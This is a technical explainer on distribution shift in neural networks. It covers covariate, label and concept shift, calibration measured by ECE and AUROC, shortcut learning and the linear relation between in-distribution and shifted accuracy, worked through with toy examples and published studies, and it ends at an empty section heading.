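# Why Neural Networks Become Unreliable Under Distribution Shift: Overconfidence, Misfiring Activations and Narrow Fine-Tuning

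## Distribution shift, activations and calibration: the basic terms

Distribution shift is any difference between the data a machine-learning model was trained on and the data it is used on. Neural networks, the models behind today's image classifiers and chatbots, usually make more mistakes after such a shift, and their confidence often falls by less than their accuracy does, or does not fall at all. Researchers have offered several explanations. The network may have learned a rule that holds only in its training data. Its confidence may match its accuracy only on familiar data. Units inside it may respond abnormally to unfamiliar inputs. Further training on a small dataset may have damaged what it learned from earlier, broader training. More than one of these can be true of the same network, which is part of why the evidence is hard to interpret.

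The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) describes a startup that wanted to build a blood test for a disease that mostly affects older men. It had blood samples from patients, but healthy men were harder to recruit, so it used blood from university students as the healthy samples. A classifier could separate the two groups almost perfectly by age, hormone levels, diet or drinking habits, but these differences would not have helped it tell a sick older man from a healthy one.

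### Kinds of shift

Suppose a classifier sorts photographs of animals into cat, chicken and dog. Each example is a pair, an image x and its correct label y. The training pairs come from the training distribution P(x, y), which determines how common dogs are, how often they stand on grass, and which label belongs to which picture. The deployment distribution Q(x, y) determines the same things for the pairs the model receives in use. Examples from P are in-distribution, and examples from a different distribution are out-of-distribution.

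P can be split into factors in two ways:

$$P(x, y) = P(x)\,P(y \mid x) = P(y)\,P(x \mid y)$$

The joint probability of an image x and its label y can be written as P(x)P(y | x) or P(y)P(x | y), where P(y | x) is the probability of a label given an image and P(x | y) is the probability of an image given its label. In most kinds of shift, one factor in one of these products changes while the other stays the same.

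Under covariate shift, the distribution of images changes, so Q(x) differs from P(x), but the correct label for any given image stays the same, so Q(y | x) = P(y | x). *Dive into Deep Learning* gives the example of a model trained on photographs of cats and dogs that then has to classify cartoons of them. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) gives a subtler example, in which the dogs in the training images are in front of grass and the new dog wears a raincoat against a dark background.

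Label shift is a change in how common each class is, without a change in what examples of each class look like. If the animal classifier is installed on a poultry farm, nine in ten pictures may show chickens, but the chickens still look like those in the training set.

The labelling rule can also change, which is often called concept shift. If the classifier's owner decides that wolf-dog crosses no longer count as dogs, the correct label for a picture of one changes even though the pixels stay the same. *Dive into Deep Learning* gives an extreme example in which all cats become "dogs" overnight and all dogs become "cats". The images would look the same as before, so inspecting them could not reveal the change.

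In subtype shift, the categories stay the same, but the test data contains new varieties of them. Santurkar, Tsipras and Mądry (2020), in *BREEDS*, ask whether a model can recognise Dalmatians as dogs when its training dogs were all Poodles and Terriers. They built such tests from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, by grouping its fine-grained classes into broad ones and randomly assigning the fine-grained classes within each broad class to either training or testing.

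Subtype shift is covariate shift in the loose sense, because a Dalmatian already counted as a dog before the shift. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) uses a stricter definition, which adds the condition that any input possible in use must also have been possible in training. Where that holds, one can estimate accuracy in use by weighting each labelled example from the training distribution by Q(x)/P(x), so that rare images which have become common count for more. If the training distribution contains no Dalmatians or no cartoons, the condition fails for them, and there are no examples of them to weight more heavily.

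The last kind of shift is the appearance of entirely new classes. Tamang and colleagues show a fox to a classifier trained only on cats and dogs. Any label it can give is wrong, and Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) say in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* that the model should make no prediction in such cases. Accuracy is not a useful measure here, but we can check whether the model's confidence drops.

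In this report, as in most other writers' work, label shift means only that the proportions of known classes have changed. Yang and colleagues use "semantic (label) shift" for the arrival of new classes.

The differences matter because it is often impossible to tell from unlabelled images which kind of shift has occurred. Suppose that dogs and cats are equally common in training, and that a certain blurry brown shape is a dog half the time and a cat the other half. The mix of images then changes in a way that would fit dogs having become nine times as common as cats. If the cause is label shift, the brown shape is now a dog 90% of the time. If the same change is due to covariate shift, the shape is still a dog only half the time. Garg and colleagues used this kind of ambiguity to prove that no method of estimating accuracy from unlabelled data works for every shift. Each method relies on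 an assumption about how the data changed, whether or not its users realise it.

### From an image to a confidence score

A neural network is a chain of simple calculations. The toy version below has three inputs, three hidden units and three outputs. The inputs measure how furry the animal in a picture looks (x₁), how long its snout is (x₂) and how much yellow the picture contains (x₃). Real image classifiers take in raw pixels instead and have to learn useful measurements for themselves.

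Each hidden unit multiplies the inputs by its own numbers, the weights, adds the results together, and adds one more number, the bias. It then applies the ReLU function, max(z, 0), which keeps a positive sum and replaces a negative one with zero. The result is the unit's activation. Suppose that training has produced these three units:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1 + 2x_2 - 1)$$

$$h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(-2x_1 + 3x_3 + 1)$$

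$$h_3 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + 2x_2 - 1)$$

An ordinary photograph of a dog arrives with x = (1, 0.5, 0). The three sums are 2, −1 and 1, so the activations are (2, 0, 1). The activations just before the output layer are the network's features, and the output layer sees nothing else of the picture. It combines them, again with weights and biases, into one raw score per class. These scores are the logits:

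$$z_{\text{cat}} = 2h_1 - 3h_3 = 1$$

$$z_{\text{chicken}} = -h_1 + 2h_2 + 2 = 0$$

$$z_{\text{dog}} = h_1 - h_2 + h_3 = 3$$

Logits can be negative and need not add up to anything in particular. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the total:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The exponentials are about 2.72, 1 and 20.09, which sum to 23.80. Dividing each by the sum gives 11% for cat, 4% for chicken and 84% for dog. The network predicts "dog", and its confidence, the probability it assigns to that prediction, is 84%.

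If the dog now wears a yellow raincoat, x₃ rises from 0 to 1 and the other inputs stay the same. The second hidden unit, previously inactive, now has an activation of 2. The logits become 1 for cat, 4 for chicken and 1 for dog, so the network wrongly answers "chicken" with 91% confidence, which is higher than its confidence in the correct answer before the raincoat was added. If yellow pictures in training nearly always showed chicks, it was sensible for the network to learn the second unit. "Activation misfiring" is a convenient but not established term for when a hidden unit activates too strongly, too weakly or for the wrong reason on an unfamiliar input.

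Softmax probabilities always sum to one, so this network cannot answer "none of these". It would classify a fox with features (2, 0, 1) as a dog with 84% probability. Multiplying all the logits by the same positive number changes the network's confidence but not its answer. Doubling the three logits of the first photograph raises the probability of "dog" to 98%, and halving them lowers it to 63%. Temperature scaling, a common correction for miscalibrated confidence, uses this property by dividing all logits by one fitted number.

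Training sets the weights and biases by lowering a loss, usually the cross-entropy loss, which for one example is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the correct label. The loss is 0.17 for the plain dog photograph and 3.09 for the dog in the raincoat. But the network can learn from the second loss only if pictures like the raincoat one are in the training set.

A language model is also a classifier. Its input is text, and its classes are the tokens (words or pieces of words) in its vocabulary. A final linear layer gives each token a logit, and softmax turns these logits into each token's probability of coming next (*LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention*, 2026). The model writes by choosing a token, adding it to the text and repeating the calculation.

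### Calibration

Confidence is useful to the extent that it matches how often the model is right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, explain the idea with 100 predictions that each have a confidence of 0.8: about 80 of them should be correct. Perfect calibration extends this to every level of confidence p:

$$\Pr(\text{answer is correct} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p$$

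The same test applies when the confidence is a figure in a chatbot's written answer ("80% sure") and not a softmax probability.

Calibration is a property of a model on a particular distribution of examples, so a model can be calibrated under P but not under Q. Nobody can check it on a single prediction, since one answer is either right or wrong. Overconfidence means that average confidence is higher than accuracy, and underconfidence is the reverse. The textbook *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) points out that a model can be overconfident in one range and underconfident in another.

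The usual summary number is the expected calibration error, or ECE. One sorts n predictions into M bins by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin B_m by the number of predictions in it:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Suppose that the animal classifier labels 100 photographs, and that the bins divide at a confidence of 0.75.

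| Bin | Predictions | Average confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.75 | 60 | 0.90 | 45 | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| 0.75 or below | 40 | 0.60 | 26 | 0.65 | 0.05 |

The ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11. Average confidence over all 100 photographs is 0.78 and accuracy is 0.71, so the model is overconfident by 0.07 on average. This is less than the ECE because underconfidence in the lower bin cancels part of the overconfidence in the upper one. Merging the two bins would lower the ECE to 0.07 without changing any prediction. ECE figures from studies that used different bins are therefore only roughly comparable.

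A model that gave every photograph a confidence of 0.71 would have an ECE of zero on this set, but its confidence would not help anyone decide which answers to double-check. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026), a study of language models in African languages, therefore treats calibration and discrimination as separate properties. Discrimination is the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones. The standard measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A perfect ranking scores 1 and chance scores 0.5, which is also what the model with constant confidence scores. The model in the table does only slightly better, at about 0.56, if all predictions in a bin are treated as equally confident.

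A model can also rank every right answer above every wrong one and still be badly overconfident. This would happen if it gave 99% confidence to each right answer and 95% to each wrong one, and half its answers were wrong.

Discrimination determines how many correct answers a model must withhold to filter out its errors. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reviews published results for language models on realistic factual questions and finds AUROC values mostly between 0.70 and 0.85. In its simulation of a well-calibrated model with an AUROC of 0.71, withholding enough doubtful answers to cut the error rate from 25% to 5% also withheld 52% of the correct ones.

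### Pretraining, fine-tuning and linear probing

Pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training, starts from random weights and uses a very large dataset. For example, the language model Llama 3 learned to predict the next token on more than 15 trillion tokens of text, according to *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026). Fine-tuning continues training a pretrained model on a smaller, more specific dataset, and full fine-tuning can change every weight. Linear probing keeps the pretrained features fixed and trains only a new output layer.

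*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) compares linear probing with full fine-tuning. In the toy classifier, linear probing could adjust only the output layer's 12 weights and biases, counting the several weights that are zero, while full fine-tuning could also adjust the hidden layer's 12. The dog in the raincoat would still produce the features (2, 2, 1) after linear probing, though the new output layer might classify them differently. Full fine-tuning might change the features themselves, even if the fine-tuning data contained no dogs or raincoats.

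The raincoat example contains two failures, lost accuracy and overconfidence, which need separate explanations. Accuracy falls when the features the network learned to rely on no longer point to the right label. This doesn't by itself make the network overconfident. If a classifier's accuracy dropped from 95% to 60% and its average confidence also dropped to 60%, it would be worse but not overconfident. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) describes such a matching drop in confidence as the desirable behaviour under shift. To explain why confidence often doesn't fall with accuracy, we need to look at the logits and the data used to calibrate them. Fine-tuning changes the weights before any unfamiliar input arrives, so we also need to ask which pretrained features survive it and how confidence changes in the process.

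## How much accuracy falls, and why the learned rule stops working

Image classifiers lose accuracy even on new photographs that researchers collected to match the original ones. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a collection of very small photographs in ten classes. They took images from the same sources as the original datasets, followed the same labelling instructions, and tested models from about a decade of research on the new sets. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. The best ImageNet model dropped from 83% to 72%.

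Chance can't explain a gap this size, because the sampling error on 10,000 images is only about one point. Overuse of the old test sets was a more plausible suspect. Researchers had tuned their models on those same images for years, and if this had inflated the scores, the newest and most heavily tuned models should have lost the most. They generally lost less than the older ones. On ImageNet, a straight line related the two accuracies, in per cent:

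$$\mathrm{acc}_{\text{new}} = 1.11\,\mathrm{acc}_{\text{old}} - 20.2$$

By this formula, a model with 60% accuracy on the old set gets 46.4% on the new one, a loss of 13.6 points, while a model with 80% gets 68.6%, a loss of 11.4 points. The experiment can't rule out that tuning inflated every model's score by a similar amount.

Accuracy depended heavily on which images were chosen. ImageNet's builders had shown candidate images to crowd workers and kept those that enough workers matched to the label. Recht and colleagues call the share of workers who pick an image its selection frequency. From one pool of correctly labelled images, they assembled three test sets with average selection frequencies of 0.73, 0.85 and 0.93. Compared with the original test set, average accuracy changed by −11.8, −3.2 and +2.1 points respectively. The headline drop comes from the first set, which they had matched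 to the original.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found a flaw in that matching. Only about ten workers had judged each image, so some mediocre pictures scored well by luck, and the unfiltered pool contained more mediocre pictures than ImageNet did. With 40 workers per image, the average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the new ones. Correcting for this left only about 3.6 points of the 11.7-point accuracy drop unexplained, so most of the drop may come from harder pictures. But the pictures may be harder mainly for models, because people are about equally accurate on both test sets, according to work cited by Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*.

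### Accuracy on the line

The straight line also appeared beyond rebuilt test sets. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to large neural networks, and plotted each one's accuracy on shifted data against its accuracy on the training distribution. They used a probit scale, which replaces an accuracy a with Φ⁻¹(a), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. This stretches differences near 0% and 100%. The R² column below gives the share of the variation that a straight line explains.

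| Training data | Shifted test data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Rebuilt test set (CIFAR-10.2) | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet | Rebuilt test set (ImageNet-V2) | 219 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 | Original test images with artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Images from 2016–2018, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife camera photographs | New cameras, pretrained models | 66 | 0.881 |
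| Wildlife camera photographs | New cameras, models trained from scratch | 63 | 0.536 |

On CIFAR-10 and several other datasets, changing a model's size, training it for longer or giving it more data from the same distribution did not change the linear relationship between its accuracy on the original test set and its accuracy on the shifted one.

Miller and colleagues offer a simple model of why this might happen. Two classes form round Gaussian clouds in d dimensions, centred at μ and −μ, each with standard deviation σ. A linear classifier with weights θ gets an accuracy of

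$$\mathrm{acc}_P = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\theta\cdot\mu}{\sigma\lVert\theta\rVert}\right)$$

The shift then moves the centre from μ to αμ + βΔ, where Δ is a random direction of length one, and multiplies the standard deviation by γ. Substituting these into the formula gives

$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_Q) = \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_P) + \frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\cdot\frac{\theta\cdot\Delta}{\lVert\theta\rVert}$$

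The last fraction is the cosine of the angle between the classifier's weights and the direction of the shift. In high dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to any fixed one, so this term is close to zero. Every linear classifier therefore lies near a line of slope α/γ. With a slope of 0.7, models with 95% and 80% accuracy would fall to about 88% and 72%.

The derivation assumes that the shift is unrelated to what the classifier relies on. If Δ points in the opposite direction to θ, the cosine is −1, and a classifier with excellent accuracy on P can have very low accuracy on Q. Real shifts can be like this, as the shortcut examples below show.

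### Effective robustness

A fitted line also gives a fairer way to compare models. Taori and colleagues imagine one model that falls from 80% to 75% under a shift and another that falls from 90% to 76%. The second is slightly better on the shifted data, but it has lost much more. They define effective robustness as accuracy under shift minus the accuracy that the line predicts:

$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_Q(f) - b\bigl(\mathrm{acc}_P(f)\bigr)$$

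Here b is the baseline fitted to ordinary models. If we use the ImageNet formula above for b, it predicts 68.6% for the first model and 79.7% for the second, so their effective robustness is +6.4 and −3.7 points.

Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions and found that most techniques meant to improve robustness gave no effective robustness on natural shifts. The main exception was training on larger and more varied data, but the gains were small. A model trained on about 11,000 ImageNet classes instead of the usual 1,000 had an effective robustness of 2.1 points, while another trained on 300 million images had −0.23. High effective robustness isn't always useful. Models trained to resist deliberately altered images averaged 6.7 points of effective robustness on one test of neighbouring video frames, but their accuracy on the harder frames was on average 8.5 points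 lower than without that training.

Variety in the training data seems to matter more than quantity. CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on images with captions, had high effective robustness on several natural shifts, as *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) discusses. Changing the size of a training set without changing its distribution leaves effective robustness unchanged. Pretraining on different data can raise it, although models tend to lose some of that advantage during fine-tuning.

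### Where the line breaks

Miller and colleagues had already found exceptions. They trained models to detect tumours in tissue images from some hospitals and tested them on images from another. Models with 95% accuracy on the familiar hospitals scored from about 50%, which is chance for a task with two possible answers, to 95% on the new one. Adding Gaussian noise to CIFAR-10 images also weakened the linear relationship between accuracy on the original and noisy images, with an R² of 0.44. The R² rose to 0.93 when the noise had the same covariance as the images, as an extension of their theoretical model predicts.

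The correlation between in-distribution accuracy and accuracy on shifted data can even turn negative. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed that noisy data combined with irrelevant "nuisance" features can be enough to cause this.

More recent work suggests that the usual tests may miss such reversals. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that many popular benchmarks show a rising line because they leave out the shifts that would penalise a model for relying on unstable patterns. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched widely used benchmarks for groups of images where the trend reverses. They found such groups, some of which made up more than half of the shifted test set.

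A rising overall line can hide a reversal. For example, suppose a classifier must tell cows from camels, which are equally common. In the training photographs, the background (grass for cows, sand for camels) matches the label 95% of the time. The animal's shape, as far as the network can make it out, gives the right label 85% of the time.

| Rule | Training distribution | Random backgrounds | Reversed backgrounds |
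|---|---|---|---|
| Use the background | 95% | 50% | 5% |
| Use the shape | 85% | 85% | 85% |

The background is a shortcut feature, meaning that it predicts the label in training but has no stable connection to it. If the background matches the label in a share q of new photographs, the background rule has accuracy q, so it beats the shape rule only when q is above 85%. On a test set of 90% ordinary photographs and 10% with reversed backgrounds, the background rule scores 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 5% = 86%, slightly above the shape rule's 85%, even though it is wrong on 95% of the reversed photographs.

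Researchers can produce this trade-off in real models. *Towards Single-Source Domain Generalized Object Detection via Causal Visual Prompts* (2025) trained detectors on buses and trucks whose colour predicted their category. Strengthening the correlation from 0.75 to 0.9 raised truck accuracy by 4.2% on data with the same bias, but lowered the truck detection score by 21% on unbiased data.

Accuracy falls moderately on rebuilt test sets and under many natural shifts, so "collapse" is a poor general description. In these cases, a linear fit from in-domain accuracy predicts the loss well. The pattern seems to extend to language models. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) treats the link between in-domain and out-of-domain performance as so strong that it must be removed statistically before different out-of-domain tests can be compared. Accuracy does collapse in some of the tissue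 models and in any model whose shortcut reverses. Average accuracy on mixed test data can miss the second case, so a good linear fit doesn't guarantee accurate predictions for every group of inputs.

### Why training chooses the shortcut

In the cow and camel example, suppose the background and shape cues err independently within each class. When they disagree, the background is right 77% of the time, because 0.95 × 0.15 is much larger than 0.05 × 0.85. The most accurate classifier for the training distribution therefore always predicts the class that the background indicates, and uses the shape only to adjust its confidence. With random backgrounds, its accuracy would be 50%, but its average confidence would still be 88%.

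It is harder to explain why networks use the background when shape alone would give a perfect score. One common explanation is simplicity bias, the tendency of gradient training to produce networks that rely on simpler patterns. Separating green pictures from yellow ones takes a much simpler function than recognising an animal from every angle.

Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, show that models can learn to rely on shortcuts even without this advantage. In their theoretical tasks, a simple linear rule based on shape always gives the correct label, whereas the background only sometimes does. They identify two causes.

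What they call a geometric skew comes from the cost of fitting many examples. They study the max-margin classifier, the linear classifier with the smallest weights that puts every training example on the correct side by a margin of at least 1. Fitting more examples by shape takes larger weights, possibly because larger datasets contain more odd-looking animals. Using the background for the majority of photographs leaves only the minority, such as cows on sand, to fit by shape, and this takes smaller weights overall. Let r be the size of the weights needed to fit the minority by shape, divided by the size needed to fit everything by shape. If the background is coded as +1 or −1, its weight w satisfies

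$$1 - 2\sqrt{r} \;\le\; w \;\le\; \frac{1}{r} - 1$$

When the minority is tiny, r is close to 0 and w must be close to 1 or larger. If the two groups are equally large and there is no correlation, r is close to 1 and w must be close to 0. Reversing a background changes the classifier's score by 2w. Once r is below 1/16, w is above 0.5, so the reversal is enough to misclassify an example that had a margin of 1.

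A statistical skew arises because gradient descent converges slowly. Suppose shape and background are each coded as +1 when they indicate a camel and −1 when they indicate a cow. Shape always matches the label, and background matches it with probability p = 0.95. The classifier's score is a × shape + b × background, and both weights start at zero. The max-margin solution has b = 0. But at the start of training every example contributes equally to the gradient, so b grows by 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9 for each unit that a grows.

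As the loss falls, the photographs with misleading backgrounds begin to count for more, because the classifier is less sure of them. Under an exponential loss, b stops growing when the two groups pull equally hard:

$$p\,e^{-(a+b)} = (1-p)\,e^{-(a-b)} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad b = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{p}{1-p} \approx 1.47$$

From then on, the background's share of the decision shrinks only because a keeps growing, like the logarithm of training time. Cutting b/a from 20% to 10% takes more than a thousand times as much training. Reversing the background doesn't change the answer in this small example, because a is larger than b, but a background more vivid than any in training could. Nagarajan and colleagues prove a more general version, in which the background's influence fades in proportion to 1/ln t, where t is training time, and fades more slowly when the correlation is stronger.

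They also isolated this effect in neural networks. They made two copies of every image, one with a helpful artificial cue and one with a misleading cue, then duplicated the helpful copies until they outnumbered the misleading ones ten to one. Duplication adds no new examples to fit, so it creates no geometric skew. The networks trained on the duplicated data still relied more on the cue, for both handwritten digits and CIFAR-10.

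Large pretrained models still had this problem in mid-2025. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested large vision-language models, which answer questions about images, on a benchmark of errors caused by spurious correlations. The best score was 37.9%. Because the benchmark was built around errors, its scores don't measure how often such errors occur in ordinary use.

### Underspecification: one training score, several rules

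Two rules can also fit the training data equally well, so something other than accuracy must determine which one the network learns. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to classify strings of parentheses. In the training data, a string was either properly nested, like (()), or had unequal numbers of opening and closing parentheses. A network could therefore classify the strings correctly by checking the nesting or just by counting each kind of parenthesis.

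All 270 networks reached at least 99% accuracy on held-out data of the same kind. Li and colleagues then gave them strings like ))((, which pass the counting test but are not properly nested. Most of the networks either rejected nearly all of these strings or accepted nearly all of them. A small third group classified strings by their first symbol alone, accepting those that began with an opening parenthesis. This rule gets half of the negative training examples wrong, so these networks can't have been using it on familiar data. Li and colleagues suspect that the rule was left over from early training, and that the networks had learned to suppress it only on familiar strings.

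Which rule a network learned depended on its number of layers and its random seed. Networks with one layer never learned nesting, while those with two or three layers could learn either of the main rules. Weight decay, a common technique that penalises large weights, favoured counting in networks with one or three layers but nesting in those with two. This is a problem for a simple version of simplicity bias, because which rule is "simplest" seems to depend on the network.

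Another 79 Transformers learned to turn English statements into questions, and they too split between two rules that agreed on all the training data. In both experiments, a network's attention patterns on familiar data (which parts of the input it weighted most) helped predict which rule it would follow on unfamiliar data. Held-out accuracy could not help predict this because it was nearly the same for all the networks.

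### Where the useful information is lost

A network that relies on a shortcut may still contain the information it needs for a better answer. Uselis and Oh (2025), in *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD Generalization*, applied linear probing to every layer of trained image classifiers in turn, not only to the final features. They measured accuracy on the worst-performing group of images, such as birds on an unusual background. Using only the original training data, they compared the best intermediate layer with the final features:

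| Dataset | Final features | Best intermediate layer |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds (birds on land or water) | 79.4% | 87.1% |
| CelebA (faces) | 56.0% | 82.0% |
| MultiCelebA (faces, several shortcuts) | 20.8% | 46.0% |

These are large gains, but Uselis and Oh used labelled examples from the shifted distribution to choose the layer, and the best layer differed between datasets. Other gains were much smaller, at 2 to 5 points on corrupted CIFAR-10 images and less than one point on two sets of unusual ImageNet photographs.

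Linear probing with shifted data helps to show where the accuracy is lost. On Waterbirds, the final features then reached 93.9% and the layer before them 94.0%. The final features therefore still contained nearly all the useful information, but the classifier fitted to ordinary data had given it the wrong weights. On a set of coloured digits, the best intermediate layer of a convolutional network was still 16.8 points more accurate than the final features, so the later layers had discarded useful information or made it hard to extract. The difference was much smaller in vision transformers, a newer type of image model, ranging from −0.2 to +1.3 points on three datasets.

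Uselis and Oh also measured how far the activations for new images were from those for training images of the same group. For rare groups in the two face datasets, this distance grew much more in the final features than in the intermediate layers. This fits the idea that the last layers specialise most in the training data, though it doesn't prove that this specialisation causes the errors.

Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Generalization through Decision Pattern Shift*, look at how much each channel, a group of related hidden units, contributes to the score for the correct class. They compare an image's contributions with the average for that class in training. The toy network from the previous section shows the calculation. Its dog logit was h₁ − h₂ + h₃, so the three hidden units contributed (2, 0, 1) for the plain dog and (2, −2, 1) for the dog in the raincoat. Decision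 pattern shift is one minus the cosine of the angle between two such lists:

$$1 - \frac{2\cdot 2 + 0\cdot(-2) + 1\cdot 1}{\sqrt{5}\,\sqrt{9}} \approx 0.25$$

Across several image datasets and convolutional networks, this number correlated at 0.78 or higher with how much an image's loss exceeded the training average for its class. Part of this correlation is built in, because the contributions approximately add up to the logit used to calculate the loss. The measure needs the correct label, so it is better suited to diagnosing errors than to predicting them on unlabelled data.

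The distribution of shifts is more informative. When Deng and colleagues corrupted CIFAR-10 images with snow, blur and reduced contrast, accuracy fell by about 25%, 50% and 70%, and the contributions moved steadily further from their training averages. In a network that had learned to read digits by their colour, randomising the colours instead split the shifts into separate clusters, apparently because each colour activated a different learned pattern. On STL-10, another collection of everyday photographs, the contributions stayed about as close to their averages as on familiar data, even though accuracy fell somewhat.

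## Why good calibration does not carry over to new data

A model can be calibrated on a group of photographs without being equally accurate on all of them. Suppose it gives every answer 80% confidence, and half of the photographs are easy and half are hard. If it classifies all of the easy ones and 60% of the hard ones correctly, its accuracy for the whole group is 0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 60% = 80%, which matches its confidence.

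Once the model is in use, easy photographs might make up only 10% of the group and hard ones 90%. The model still gives each photograph 80% confidence, because its output depends only on the photograph. Its accuracy on the group is now 0.1 × 100% + 0.9 × 60% = 64%. The model is therefore overconfident by 16 percentage points, even though its accuracy on each kind of photograph hasn't changed.

To put this generally, let a(x) be the probability that the model's answer to input x is correct. Its accuracy at confidence p on the new distribution is an average of a(x) over the inputs that receive that confidence:

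$$\Pr_Q(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = \mathbb{E}_Q\bigl[a(x) \mid \text{confidence} = p\bigr]$$

Covariate shift leaves a(x) unchanged but changes how much each input counts in the average, which can make the model either overconfident or underconfident. If 90% of the photographs were easy, accuracy would be 96% and the model would be underconfident by 16 points. The model becomes overconfident when the new data contain a larger share of the inputs on which its accuracy is lower than its confidence.

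### What a model would need to stay calibrated

The model in the example could have avoided the problem by giving easy photographs 100% confidence and hard ones 60%. All inputs with the same confidence would then have the same chance of being classified correctly, so changing the mix would not affect accuracy at either level. Average confidence would fall to 64%, the same as the model's accuracy.

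The same holds for any model whose probabilities equal the true P(y | x) for every possible input. Under covariate shift Q(y | x) = P(y | x), so the confidence of each prediction is still its true chance of being correct, even if the input has become more or less common. The model could still be miscalibrated under label shift or concept shift, because these can change P(y | x).

Training with cross-entropy loss does push a model towards the true probabilities. The expected loss over the training distribution is

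$$L = \sum_x P(x)\Bigl[-\sum_y P(y \mid x)\,\ln p_y(x)\Bigr]$$

where p_y(x) is the probability the model gives to label y. The expression in brackets is smallest when p_y(x) = P(y | x). Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, note that this guarantees calibration only at the minimum of the loss and with infinite data. In practice, overfitting and a poor match between the model and the task can both spoil it.

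The other obstacle is that the loss does not depend on inputs that never occur in the training distribution, and more data from that distribution would not change this. If P(x) is zero for cartoons, cartoons contribute nothing to the loss. Two networks that agree on every photograph and disagree on every cartoon have the same loss, so the data can't be used to identify the one with the right probabilities. Inputs that are rare in training have a milder version of this problem, since errors on them barely raise the loss. The network's probabilities for such inputs depend on how it extrapolates from more common ones. The next section examines inputs that are very far from the training data.

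### Two worlds with the same photographs

Garg and colleagues proved that no method can use unlabelled photographs from the new distribution to measure how far accuracy has fallen under every shift. Such photographs are often easy to collect, but they can't always be used to correct the model's confidence.

The proof starts by granting more than anyone has in practice: complete knowledge of the training distribution P(x, y) and of the new inputs Q(x), as if from infinitely many examples. Only the labels of the new inputs, Q(y | x), remain unknown. But a classifier's accuracy depends on them. If f(x) is the classifier's answer to x, then

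$$\mathrm{acc}_Q(f) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim Q}\bigl[Q(f(x) \mid x)\bigr]$$

Suppose that two possible worlds fit everything known so far but have different label probabilities for some of the new inputs. In a task with two classes, there is always a classifier that gives each of these inputs the label that is more probable in the second world than in the first, so it is more accurate in the second world. Any method of estimating accuracy gets the same data in both worlds and returns the same estimate, which must be wrong in at least one of them. A method can therefore be right for every classifier only if only one Q(y | x) fits the available facts.

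The blurry brown shape from the first section is a dog half the time in one world and 90% of the time in the other. So a model that answers "dog" with 50% confidence is calibrated on this shape in the first world and underconfident by 40 points in the second.

It follows that no method can recalibrate every model under every shift using only unlabelled data. A calibrated model's average confidence equals its accuracy, and anyone can compute average confidence without labels. A method that always restored calibration would therefore give the accuracy without labels, which the proof rules out. This limit applies to the worst case. A particular classifier may have the same accuracy in both worlds, and a method may work well on the shifts that actually occur.

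The difficulty remains when a model returns several plausible labels instead of one. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (Han, Qu and colleagues, 2026) studies rules that must include the correct label at least, say, 90% of the time for every class. Always returning every label would meet this requirement but would be useless. Suppose some new images might be dogs in one possible world but never are in another. A rule that has to work in both worlds must often include "dog" for these images, which makes its answers needlessly long in the second.

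### Assumptions that restore a guarantee

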